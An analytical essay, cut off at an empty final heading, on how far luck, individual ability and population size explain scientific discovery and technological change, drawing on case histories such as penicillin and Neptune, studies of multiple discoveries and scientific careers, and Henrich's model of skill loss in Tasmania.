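In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, returned from holiday and noticed that mould had contaminated one of his plates and that the bacteria around it were dissolving. This took a good deal of luck. Most moulds would not have affected the bacteria this way, and later attempts to reproduce the plate suggest that the mould had to start growing before the bacteria did, which cool weather probably allowed. But Fleming had earlier discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears that dissolves some bacteria, so he was better prepared than most to see why the plate was interesting.

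Fleming found that fluid from the mould killed many dangerous bacteria and did not seem to harm animals. He named the active substance penicillin, but he and his assistants could not purify it, and he did little more to turn it into a medicine.

About ten years later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began studying substances that microbes use to kill one another. They worked in Oxford, and Chain came across Fleming's paper while searching the literature. Their colleague Norman Heatley worked out how to extract penicillin by changing the acidity of the fluid, so that the penicillin passed from water into a solvent and back. On 25 May 1940 the team gave eight mice a deadly dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. By the next morning only the four treated mice were alive.

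The Oxford work was deliberate, but it also needed luck and trial and error. Penicillin can kill guinea pigs, so testing it on them first might have ended the project. To produce more of the drug, American researchers later tested moulds from many sources and found an excellent one on a melon from a market in Peoria, Illinois. The search had good feedback because they could measure how much penicillin each mould produced.

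Fleming's accident saved the Oxford team a lot of searching, but it did not produce a drug, and it may not have been essential. Several scientists had reported before 1928 that moulds can stop bacteria from growing, and someone who followed up one of those reports might also have found penicillin.

### Neptune and general relativity

Astronomers calculated where Neptune should be before they found it. By the 1840s they knew that Uranus was not following the path predicted by Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England independently assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated that planet's position. Le Verrier's prediction reached the Berlin Observatory by letter on 23 September 1846, and that night Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. The planets all stay close to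 a single circle around the sky, so a search one degree to either side of the prediction covered two of that circle's 360 degrees.

Le Verrier and Adams were also lucky. Both relied on a rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets, and it led them to place Neptune much too far from the Sun. The orbits they calculated were wrong but happened to give nearly the right direction for Neptune in the 1840s. Le Verrier later applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's law allows, and predicted another planet close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, but it does not exist.

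In 1915, Albert Einstein explained the drift in Mercury's orbit with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. *Limits to Learning* attributes this kind of achievement to the recombination of existing ideas. Many people lived in a culture that contained Galileo's principle of relativity, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, Riemann's geometry of curved spaces and the Michelson-Morley experiment on the speed of light. The essay says Einstein's brain "just happened to be the one" in which these ideas first combined.

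The essay is right about the ingredients, and its case is fairly good for special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905, because Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already published much of the mathematics. General relativity fits less well. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight, and took this as a clue that gravity and acceleration are closely related. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, directed him to Riemann's geometry. Einstein then published an incorrect version of the theory, which accounted for less than half of the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. His final equations, published in November 1915, accounted for all of it.

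Einstein did proceed by trial and error, but physical principles heavily guided his search. He required any new theory to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and to conserve energy, and he seriously considered only a handful of versions. Someone combining the physics and mathematics of 1907 at random would have had vastly more to try. "Recombination" describes the materials Einstein used, but it does not explain how he chose among the possible combinations.

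The mathematician David Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations in the same month, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the problem that summer, so this was not an independent discovery. Nobody can know how long the theory would have taken without Einstein. Statistics on simultaneous discoveries are better evidence of how replaceable scientists are in general.

The theory also predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by up to 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree), twice the value given by Newton's theory. British astronomers tested the prediction during the solar eclipse of May 1919, when they could photograph stars close to the Sun. Their best photographs, from Brazil, gave 1.98 arcseconds, and others from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61. A second telescope in Brazil gave a value close to Newton's, but the astronomers set that result aside because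 the telescope had lost focus.

In 1911 Einstein predicted only half the bending of starlight by the Sun that he later calculated from general relativity. A German expedition travelled to Russia to test the earlier prediction during an eclipse in August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians detained several of the astronomers. A good measurement would have contradicted Einstein. He was lucky to avoid that embarrassment, but the luck did not help him find the equations of general relativity.

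### Why wheeled suitcases came so late

*Limits to Learning* also asks why Einstein never thought of putting wheels on his suitcase. The example is popular because the invention looks easy. Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, had the idea in 1970 when he was carrying two heavy cases through an airport and saw a man rolling a machine on a wheeled platform. Sadow fitted a suitcase with four small wheels and a strap, and received a patent in 1972.

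But other inventors had patented a wheeled trunk in 1887 and a wheeled suitcase in 1945, before Sadow. Few travellers needed wheels while porters carried their bags, and small wheels were of little use on rough streets. Mass air travel later brought long walks across smooth floors. Even then, several department stores turned Sadow down, and he later blamed men's pride in carrying the luggage. Most of the delay is therefore weak evidence about people's ability to have the idea.

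The wheeled suitcase's later development is better evidence of limited insight. Sadow's suitcase wobbled when pulled by its strap and easily fell over. In 1987 Robert Plath, an airline pilot, made one that rolled upright on two wheels with a stiff handle. Wheeled suitcases had by then been on sale for some fifteen years and their main fault was obvious to users, yet the better design did not catch on until an unusually frequent traveller worked on it.

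In the Americas before Columbus, some toys had wheels, but nobody is known to have used wheeled vehicles. Henrich told Patel that he does not accept the usual explanation, a lack of suitable animals, because dogs and llamas can pull carts. However, the llamas lived in the Andes, far from the people who made the toys, and a dog cannot pull very much. Here too, people had the basic idea, and it is hard to tell whether they overlooked a good use for it or had none.

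### What case histories cannot show

We cannot estimate from these cases how often discoveries depend on luck. People retell the story of Fleming's plate because it is a good story and led to a famous drug. Nobody recorded how many contaminated plates other bacteriologists washed and forgot, or how many of those could have led to something useful. Failed attempts to process cassava also went unrecorded. For expeditions, the bias is toward failures, because the disasters became famous while many parties that relied on local guides and came home safely did not.

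"Lucky" also has several meanings. The spore that landed on Fleming's plate was an accident. If Amazonians first grated cassava to store it, they were lucky that grating also served another purpose. Le Verrier's luck, if it was luck, lay in his choice of problem. He used the same reasoning to predict a planet beyond Uranus, which was found, and one near Mercury, which was not. Choosing a good problem can also be a skill, and one success and one failure are too few to show whether he was skilled or lucky.

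## Luck in scientific careers and simultaneous inventions

To get past the limits of case histories, some researchers have counted discoveries that several people made independently, drugs that began with an accident, and the researchers needed to keep a technology improving. They have also measured where a scientist's best paper falls in the order of their work.

### Lists of multiple discoveries

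A multiple discovery, or "multiple", is one that two or more people make independently, usually at about the same time, as Le Verrier and Adams did with Neptune. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiples. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist and does not depend on any single inventor. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes one of their examples. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

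The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 cases and proposed, in a 1961 passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", even those that only one person seems to have made. A discovery can seem to have only one discoverer because others stopped working on it when they heard that somebody else had finished.

Merton did not think multiple discoveries ruled out genius. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries other scientists would eventually have made, though it would have taken a considerable number of them. Merton's best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, who shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other scientists, so on this view it would have taken about thirty people to replace him.

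Merton also saw a weakness in the word "inevitable", because the lists name the people who succeeded and leave out everyone who worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody knows how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

### The Poisson model

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested in the late 1970s whether chance could explain how many multiples have two discoverers, how many have three, and so on. The test uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent opportunities and each has a small probability of success. If possible discoveries have λ discoverers on average, the probability that a given one has exactly k is

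P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

If 100 scientists work on a problem and each has a 1% chance of solving it, then λ = 1. There is a 37% chance that nobody solves it, a 37% chance that exactly one person does, and a 26% chance of a multiple. The second column of the table applies the formula to 1,000 such problems. The third applies it to 1,070 ordinary problems with λ = 0.9 and 30 popular ones with λ = 5, numbers chosen here to match Merton's list.

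| Independent discoverers | All problems alike | A few popular problems | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 435 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | 393 | not listed |
| 2 | 184 | 179 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 57 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 12 | 11 |

Simonton found that the simple model fitted well, and it does fit the numbers of doubles, triples and quadruples. But Merton's list has 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers, and the model predicts about one. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large multiples in Merton's list, in a set of 1,434 that they attribute to Simonton, and in two modern collections. They conclude that the Poisson model is wrong. But the excess disappears if a few problems attract far more attention than the rest (third column), so a smaller correction may be enough.

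The model is hard to reconcile with the view that the spirit of the times makes each discovery inevitable. For only 1% of possible discoveries to go unmade, λ would have to be about 4.6, and quadruples would then outnumber doubles, but Merton's list has ten doubles for every quadruple. A defender of the view can reply that news of the first success stops others from finishing. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) includes this effect in its model of the same theorem being proved twice, where a second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before word of the first has spread. A discovery that ten people were about to make may therefore be listed as a double.

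The fit is weak evidence against genius. If one exceptional scientist had a 50% chance of solving each problem and fifty others had a 1% chance each, the average would still be one discoverer per problem, and the expected number of doubles per thousand problems would rise only from 184 to 191. It would be hard to tell from a list of multiples whether one scientist was exceptional or all were equally able.

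A Poisson pattern also doesn't mean that scientists think at random. Goals per football match roughly follow the same distribution, even though the players are aiming. If anything, multiples are evidence against pure accident. A discovery that depended on a one-in-a-million accident would rarely happen twice in the same decade, so one that several people made independently at about the same time must have been within reach of people with the right training.

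*Creativity in Science* (Simonton, 2004) retells an informal experiment by the psychologist Herbert Simon that shows how easily applied mathematicians could find the formula for Planck's radiation law. At separate lunches, Simon asked eight of them for a smooth formula to fit data that followed an exponential curve at one end and a straight line at the other. Five found Planck's formula within minutes, without knowing what it was. However, Simon had already cleaned up the data and described both ends of the curve, and none of the five had to work out what the formula meant for physics.

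### How similar and how common multiples are

*Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) defines multiples as independent expressions of a "similar" theory, form, model or invention, but critics object that the similarity is often slight. Almost any invention can count as a multiple if the label is broad enough. Ogburn and Thomas, for example, credited the steamboat to five men, but those men built different boats over several decades, and the later builders could learn from the earlier ones. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn similarly argued that the supposed co-discoverers of the conservation of energy had said rather different things, which look like one discovery only to someone who already knows the finished principle.

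Modern data sets need a rule for what counts as the same discovery, and that rule can misclassify papers. Li and colleagues looked for influential papers that had displaced the same older paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old one. They treat such papers as multiples and conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. One of their examples is the double helix, which Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling published on in 1953 alongside Watson and Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results, so the two papers were not independent. The measure can also miss true multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that it can fail completely when one simultaneous paper cites the other.

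Even a perfect list would not show what proportion of discoveries are multiples. Henrich and Muthukrishna write of the "near ubiquity of multiple invention" and take it as evidence that networks matter more than singular geniuses. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that measured the rate, and they found it to be low:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project.
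- Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure they work out in a shared database, often before publication. Between 1999 and 2017, separate teams were working on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases.
- Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so its patent office had to settle rival claims. It decided 1,329 such disputes between 1998 and 2014, about one for every 5,000 patents.

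New Things Under the Sun uses the rates for academic papers to estimate what would happen if scientists abandoned their ideas. If somebody else had a 2% to 3% chance of publishing each abandoned idea in any given year, 54% to 67% of those ideas would still be unpublished after twenty years.

Important ideas attract many more teams when people can see their importance in advance, as with proteins that look likely to be highly cited. If each missing idea had a 10% chance of being rediscovered every year, only 12% would still be missing after twenty years. The Cold War offers a rough check, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked for decades with little contact. When it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem he had failed to solve for twenty years. Nobody he had asked in America could solve it either.

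The claim that individuals are replaceable is fairly plausible for famous goals that many people are pursuing, but much weaker for discoveries whose value became clear only afterwards, such as penicillin.

### When scientists publish their best work

Other studies follow individual scientists through their careers. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, examined 2,887 physicists who had published at least ten papers over at least 20 years, without long gaps. They measured each paper's impact by its citations in the ten years after publication.

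Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any paper they published, from the first to the last. They call this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale made him retire. Most physicists publish their biggest success in the first twenty years, but only because they publish more papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each person's papers, the pattern over time did not change.

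If luck were the only influence, physicists who wrote equally many papers would differ only by chance. The real differences were larger and more consistent than that. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed that a paper's citations are

c = Q × p,

where p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from the same distribution for everybody, and Q is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays the same. A scientist with Q = 1.2 would have to write at least 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a scientist with Q = 10 could expect one with 250. In a test on 823 physicists with long records, the difference in Q between the first and second halves of the career was no larger than chance would produce for 95% of them.

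Their estimates suggest that luck explains most of the variation between single papers but much less of the variation between whole careers. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of p (luck) is 0.93 and that of Q (lasting differences between scientists) is 0.21, so luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in a single paper's citations. An increase of one standard deviation in p multiplies the citations by 2.6, and the same increase in Q multiplies them by 1.6. But luck averages out over many papers. In a typical career of 28 papers, the variance due to luck in the average falls to 0.93/28, or about 0.03, so Q accounts for about 86% of the differences between careers.

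"Luck" here covers everything that varies between a scientist's papers, which includes accidents but also how well the scientist chose the problem and how hard they worked on it. The sample leaves out everyone who gave up research early, including people whose careers ended because of bad luck.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the random-impact rule and the Q model also describe artistic careers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, found nearly the same among programmers who publish free software, though their biggest successes came slightly early. But *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found that the rule failed for academics tracked around the time they got tenure, and *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that the timing of a researcher's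 most disruptive paper, unlike that of the most cited one, is not entirely random.

Successes also come in clusters. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) models a career as including a period when a person's work is better than usual, and *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) confirms that a scientist's five most cited papers tend to appear close together. This is compatible with the random-impact rule, because the streak can begin at any point, but a run of good papers looks more like somebody making use of a good idea than a series of separate lucky draws.

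### What the personal factor measures

Q is not necessarily talent. Sinatra and colleagues say they do not know how far it depends on education, institution or field, and that the model would be mathematically the same if Q stood for one of those.

*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) shows that early luck can create a lasting advantage even among equally talented scientists. In its simulation, 1,000 identical scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first citations fall at random. Authors then mostly copy citations from earlier papers, and are more likely to copy a citation to a scientist who is already well known. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If those 25 papers were distributed among the scientists at random, the chance of this would be about 0.2%.

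Real careers show a similar effect. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which applicants who narrowly won a grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost. In their own data on programmers, they separated a lasting personal factor from momentum, the temporary boost that one success gives to the next few. The personal factor explained only about a fifth of the tendency for successful people to stay successful. They call the personal factor positional advantage rather than ability because it may include reputation.

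But a model that leaves out talent does not show that talent is absent. Simkin notes that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, are among the most cited 0.93% of mathematicians, which would not happen if citations were completely random. The career studies establish that people differ in lasting ways, but not how much of the difference comes from their minds and how much from their circumstances.

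### How many discoveries are accidents

Simonton separates true serendipity, in which people find something they were not looking for, from pseudo-serendipity, in which they find what they wanted by an unexpected route. Simonton's table of 23 examples includes Columbus's arrival in America, X-rays and Teflon. A selection of famous cases cannot show how often serendipity occurs, but the rate can be estimated better for medicines because there is a complete list of approved drugs.

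In *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012) examined 1,437 drugs on the market and traced 84 of them (5.8%) to a lucky event, 31 to an incident in a laboratory and 53 to an unexpected observation in patients. Another 263 were chemical relatives of those 84. Together the two groups make up 24% of the drugs studied and 35% of the cancer drugs.

Which figure is right depends on the question. About a quarter of drugs would perhaps not exist in their present form without an accident. But chemists deliberately designed the 263 relatives after the accident had shown them where to look, so the larger figure credits luck with a good deal of planned work. Both figures also omit planned trial and error, which matters for the wider claim. A company that tests thousands of compounds to find one that works is relying on trial and error but not on serendipity,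 since it finds what it was looking for.

### Why more scientists have not brought faster progress

George3d6 uses the history of physics to argue that intelligence is not what limits progress. In the early twentieth century, physicists came from a small group of fairly rich European and American men. George3d6 estimates that the pool of possible scientists has since grown at least a hundredfold, and there are hundreds of times as many working scientists. Yet going from perhaps a hundred thinkers to a hundred thousand did not produce anything a thousand times better than general relativity. Physics has slowed down since about 1950, and its progress since then has come largely from big, expensive experiments.

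Economists have measured something similar outside physics. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the number of researchers, estimated from research spending and wages. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18. Across the United States economy, research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021) reports a similar decline in how far new papers and patents displace older work, though a single missing citation can reverse the type of score it uses, according to *Uncovering simultaneous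 breakthroughs*.

The usual explanation is that people found the easier ideas first, leaving harder problems for later scientists, who also have to learn more before they can contribute. This fits the figures for chips better than the idea that adding researchers doesn't help. Chips kept improving at a steady rate as the number of researchers grew, and progress would presumably have slowed drastically if that number had stayed at its 1970s level.

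The two explanations partly overlap, because physicists also did the cheap experiments first. A particle accelerator that costs billions and takes a decade to build limits physicists however clever they are, so George3d6 may well be right about some parts of physics.

Adding scientists is also a poor test of what greater intelligence would do, because it adds many able people but makes the best one only slightly abler. If ability follows a bell curve, the best person out of 100,000 should be about 4.4 standard deviations above average, and the best out of ten million, a pool a hundred times larger, about 5.3.

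Crediting progress to trial and error rather than intelligence does not make the slowdown easier to explain. Each new scientist adds another series of attempts and another link in the network, as well as another brain. If a hundredfold increase in physicists achieved little, so did the hundredfold increase in attempts that came with it.

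## Population size and technology in the historical record

If populations do the inventing, as the collective-brain account holds, larger and better connected populations should invent more and lose fewer skills. Researchers have looked for this pattern among islands, continents, hunter-gatherer societies and American counties. Much of this work starts from a mathematical model that Joseph Henrich published in 2004 to explain how a population could lose useful skills even though its members were as able as anyone else.

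### Henrich's model of copying

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines N learners who all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them end up worse than that expert, since nobody can work out everything an expert knows by watching. A few do better, through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. In each generation the average skill changes by

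change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N).

Skill can be measured on any scale, such as an archery score. The number a is how far the most common result falls short of the expert's skill, so it is large for techniques that are hard to copy. The number b measures how widely the learners' results vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the curve Henrich chose for the distribution of results, which has a long tail on the high side.

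The formula compares each generation's best performer with the last. The most common result lies a below the old expert, and the best of N results lies on average b(0.577 + ln N) above the most common one. The difference between these two distances is the gain or loss. Skill stays level when they are equal, which happens at the critical population size

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577).

Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, gives an example with archers. A grandmaster who scores 150 trains a class of novices, whose most common score afterwards is 30, so a = 120. If b = 20, the critical class size is e^5.423, or about 227. In a class of 1,000, the best novice should score about 180 and become a better grandmaster than the last one. In a class of ten, the best novice should score only about 88 and would then have to teach the next class.

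### What Tasmania lost

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 of them could learn any one craft, leaving out children and old people and assuming that men and women practised different crafts.

In the model, a fall in population causes only some skills to start deteriorating. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, skills with a difficulty (a/b) between about 7.5 and 8.9 would go from improving to deteriorating. Easier skills would continue to improve, and harder ones would already have been declining. Henrich thinks this fits the record, because Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while other technologies disappeared.

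Bone tools are the clearest loss. At Rocky Cape, on Tasmania's north coast, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3 to 1 7,000 years ago to 15 to 1 by 4,000 years ago, and bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from Tasmanian sites around the same time. Europeans also found no boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers or sewn clothing in Tasmania, although people across the strait on the mainland had them.

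Henrich argues that the climate cannot explain this. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego ate similar foods in a colder climate, and had bows, harpoons, nets and sewn capes. Making one kind of arrow took them 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with peoples further north.

Critics dispute both the losses and the explanation. In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), the anthropologist Dwight Read argues that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed, and that people more often drop a skill because they have changed how they get food than because they lack experts to copy. Henrich replied that learners could hardly have decided a boomerang took too much effort to master if nobody on the island threw one.

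Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, note that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians definitely stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians still made woven baskets and bark canoes, which are harder to make, so a shortage of skilled people should not have stopped them from making bone points. They may no longer have needed the points, which they had perhaps used to make clothes. One archaeologist suspects that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich answers that later layers contain seal bones but no fish bones.

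Henrich had also written that mainland Aboriginal peoples had "hundreds" of tools that the Tasmanians lacked. Collard and colleagues traced this figure to a rough guess that combined several peoples. They give systematic counts of food-getting tools for five populations. The table lists these counts and the average number of parts per tool.

| Population | Situation | Tools | Parts in all | Parts per tool |
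|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmanians | isolated island | 11 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Tiwi | islands with little outside contact | 11 | 14 | 1.3 |
| Groote Eylandt | island in contact with the mainland | 13 | 32 | 2.5 |
| Arrernte | mainland | 16 | 42 | 2.6 |
| Pitapita | mainland | 15 | 63 | 4.2 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the range but not outliers. Yet the two isolated populations had much simpler tools than the other three, as Henrich would expect. In a 2006 paper, Henrich allows for temperature and finds the same pattern. The Tasmanians' most complex tools had about a quarter of the predicted number of parts and the Tiwi's had less than half, while the most complex tools on Groote Eylandt had close to the predicted number. The Andaman Islanders are an exception. They had more complex tools than predicted although they lived some 130 km off the coast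 of Asia, and Henrich has only slight evidence that visitors taught them anything.

The Australian islands are therefore fairly good evidence that isolated people had simpler tools, but much weaker evidence that a shrinking population made the Tasmanians lose complex tools.

### Do learners copy the best?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object to the assumption that everyone copies the best performer. In simulations, population size has no effect on skill if children copy only a parent or copy whatever most people do. Several studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents.

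In his 2004 paper, Henrich had considered a case in which some learners copy the best person and the rest copy a parent. He calculated that change becomes slower but the critical population stays the same. The dispute therefore depends on whether at least some learners look for the most skilled people. The research that Vaesen and colleagues cite on Siberian hunter-gatherers is compatible with a weaker form of the model, because these people learn from their parents first and then refine their skills in several ways, including copying successful people.

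Another objection is that the model treats learners' shortfall in skill as fixed, whereas a small population could make up for a lack of gifted learners by practising for longer. A decline in skill also need not lead to the loss of a technique. In an example from Vaesen and colleagues, people whose daily catch with nets falls from 100 fish to 90 might keep using nets because they have fewer people to feed.

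### Kremer's comparison of continents

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a broader model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, however many other people there are, and that everyone can use each invention. If A is the level of technology, P the population and g the inventiveness of one person, then

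growth rate of A = g × P.

The model also assumes that, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer people, because populations grew until food ran short. Together, the two assumptions imply that the world population's percentage growth rate should double when the population doubles. Kremer found that estimates of world population roughly followed this rule from prehistory until the 1960s. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes a similar feedback between population and technology.

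A single upward trend is weak evidence, because many other things also increased over those millennia. Kremer therefore compared land masses that lost contact when the ice melted. The larger ones could hold more people from the start, so they should have invented more and become more densely populated. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4, and Australia and Tasmania about 0.03 each. The people of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out a few thousand years after the sea isolated them.

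The order is broadly as predicted, but the last two figures fit poorly. Australia is over a hundred times the size of Tasmania but had no higher density. With the 4,000 inhabitants that Henrich assumes, Tasmania would have been about twice as densely populated as Australia, probably because much of Australia is desert. Density thus depends on land and climate as well as on technology. Eurasia also had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. Five land masses are too few to separate these influences from the effect of population.

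### Toolkits of farmers and hunter-gatherers

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools that ten Pacific island societies used around the time of early European contact, as well as the parts of each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counts as one part, and a baited crab trap, which counts as 16.

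Larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. In a lecture also called *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich gives correlations with population size of 0.71 for the number of kinds and 0.81 for complexity, so differences in population could account for between half and two-thirds of the variation. The number of kinds grew much more slowly than population, however. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people as Malekula, the smallest society in the sample, but about five and a half times as many kinds of tools (71 against 13).

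*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, a 2013 study that Collard also led, found a weaker relationship in 40 farming and herding groups. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the number of parts. It remained the only significant predictor when the analysis included the risk of food shortages.

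Hunter-gatherers show no such effect. By 2016, Collard and colleagues had found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation. The two studies of food producers supported an effect of population size, but the six studies of hunter-gatherers did not. One of those six covered 85 groups in western North America, and another covered 49 groups from several continents. The risk of running out of food was usually the best predictor, since people who would go hungry if a hunt failed tend to make specialised tools. Two of the six studies used the same data on 20 groups, so the six were not all independent.

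Henrich answers that these studies measured the wrong population. The model concerns everyone who exchanges techniques, and hunter-gatherers on a continent may learn from people far outside the group an anthropologist counted. One widely used data set covers only about a quarter of the Tasmanians. Collard and colleagues reply that researchers mostly estimated farmers' populations the same way and still found an effect. Their point is fair for the farmers and herders, but less so for the Pacific islanders, because the sea gives an island's population a clearer boundary.

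Small groups can also have very complex tools. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, a later paper by Read, cites the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, who numbered a few hundred. Henrich cites the same people as evidence for the opposite view. After an epidemic in the early nineteenth century, they had no kayaks or bows for decades, until migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them in the 1860s. A few hundred people could evidently maintain a complex technology for a long time, but they could lose it if those who understood it died suddenly. They recovered the technology quickly once the migrants arrived, which suggests that they had lacked teachers rather than ability.

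Archaeologists have extended the idea to the first appearance of art and advanced weapons, which different regions acquired at different times. Powell and colleagues proposed in 2009 that each region acquired them when its population became dense enough. Collard and colleagues find that the dates fit this proposal for Africa and the Levant but not for much of Asia. Newer genetic estimates suggest that Europe's population was unusually low when art and advanced weapons appeared there.

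### Which way the cause runs

A correlation between population and technology does not show which causes the other, since better fishing gear can feed more people. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (Read and Andersson 2019) argues that complex culture leads to dense populations more than the reverse. In Kremer's model, population and technology each affect the other, so even its supporters should expect part of the correlation to come from technology's effect on population.

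Islands help with this problem because tools do not change an island's size. In the Pacific, larger islands had larger populations and more tools. But a larger island may also have more kinds of coast and fish, which require more kinds of tools. The ten societies were also not fully independent cases, since many Pacific peoples descend from the same seafarers and inherited some of the same techniques.

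Vaesen and colleagues add that large societies have specialists. A full-time canoe builder gets more practice than someone who also fishes and farms, so tools could become more complex without any of the copying in Henrich's model. This is a stronger objection to the model than to the wider claim about human achievement, because specialisation is another way people depend on a large population.

These problems would remain even if researchers compared many more societies, because population sizes were not assigned at random. Laboratory experiments can at least vary group size directly.

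### Patents in American counties

Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study in which Winkler and colleagues combined patents with American census data from 1880 to 1940 to compare many counties under the same laws. More populous counties produced more patents per person. This goes beyond Kremer's assumption that each person's chance of inventing is the same whatever the population size. It fits the idea that people invent more when they have more ideas to combine.

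The advantage was larger in counties with a greater variety of surnames, which Winkler and colleagues used as a sign of differences in culture, family tradition and occupation. The results were similar for breakthrough patents, identified by the new concepts they introduced. Among people with the same surname, those in more diverse counties produced more patents. This makes it less likely that a few inventive families explain the result, but the more ambitious members of a family could still have moved to more diverse counties.

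To deal with this, Winkler and colleagues used events that sent immigrants to some counties for reasons unrelated to their inventiveness. Famines abroad affected when people left, and new railway lines affected where they settled. The method is sensible, but railways also bring customers and materials, which can encourage invention even without immigration. The comparison is convincing only to the extent that it separates these effects from the effect of different people arriving.

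The model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) suggests why connections between populations should matter. In it, the number of tools that come from lucky leaps grows with the square of the population, and the number that come from combining existing tools grows with its fourth power. One connected population would then have twice as many tools from lucky leaps, and eight times as many from combinations, as the same population split into two separate halves. Actual toolkits grow far more slowly with population. By the square rule, Hawaii would have had some 60,000 times as many tools as Malekula, so such formulas can indicate only the direction of the effect.

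Henrich and Muthukrishna also argue that too much connection can slow innovation, because everyone adopts the same early solution and neglects others that might have become better. Electric cars made up over a third of American car production in 1900, but they largely disappeared after Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

### Population size and individual ability

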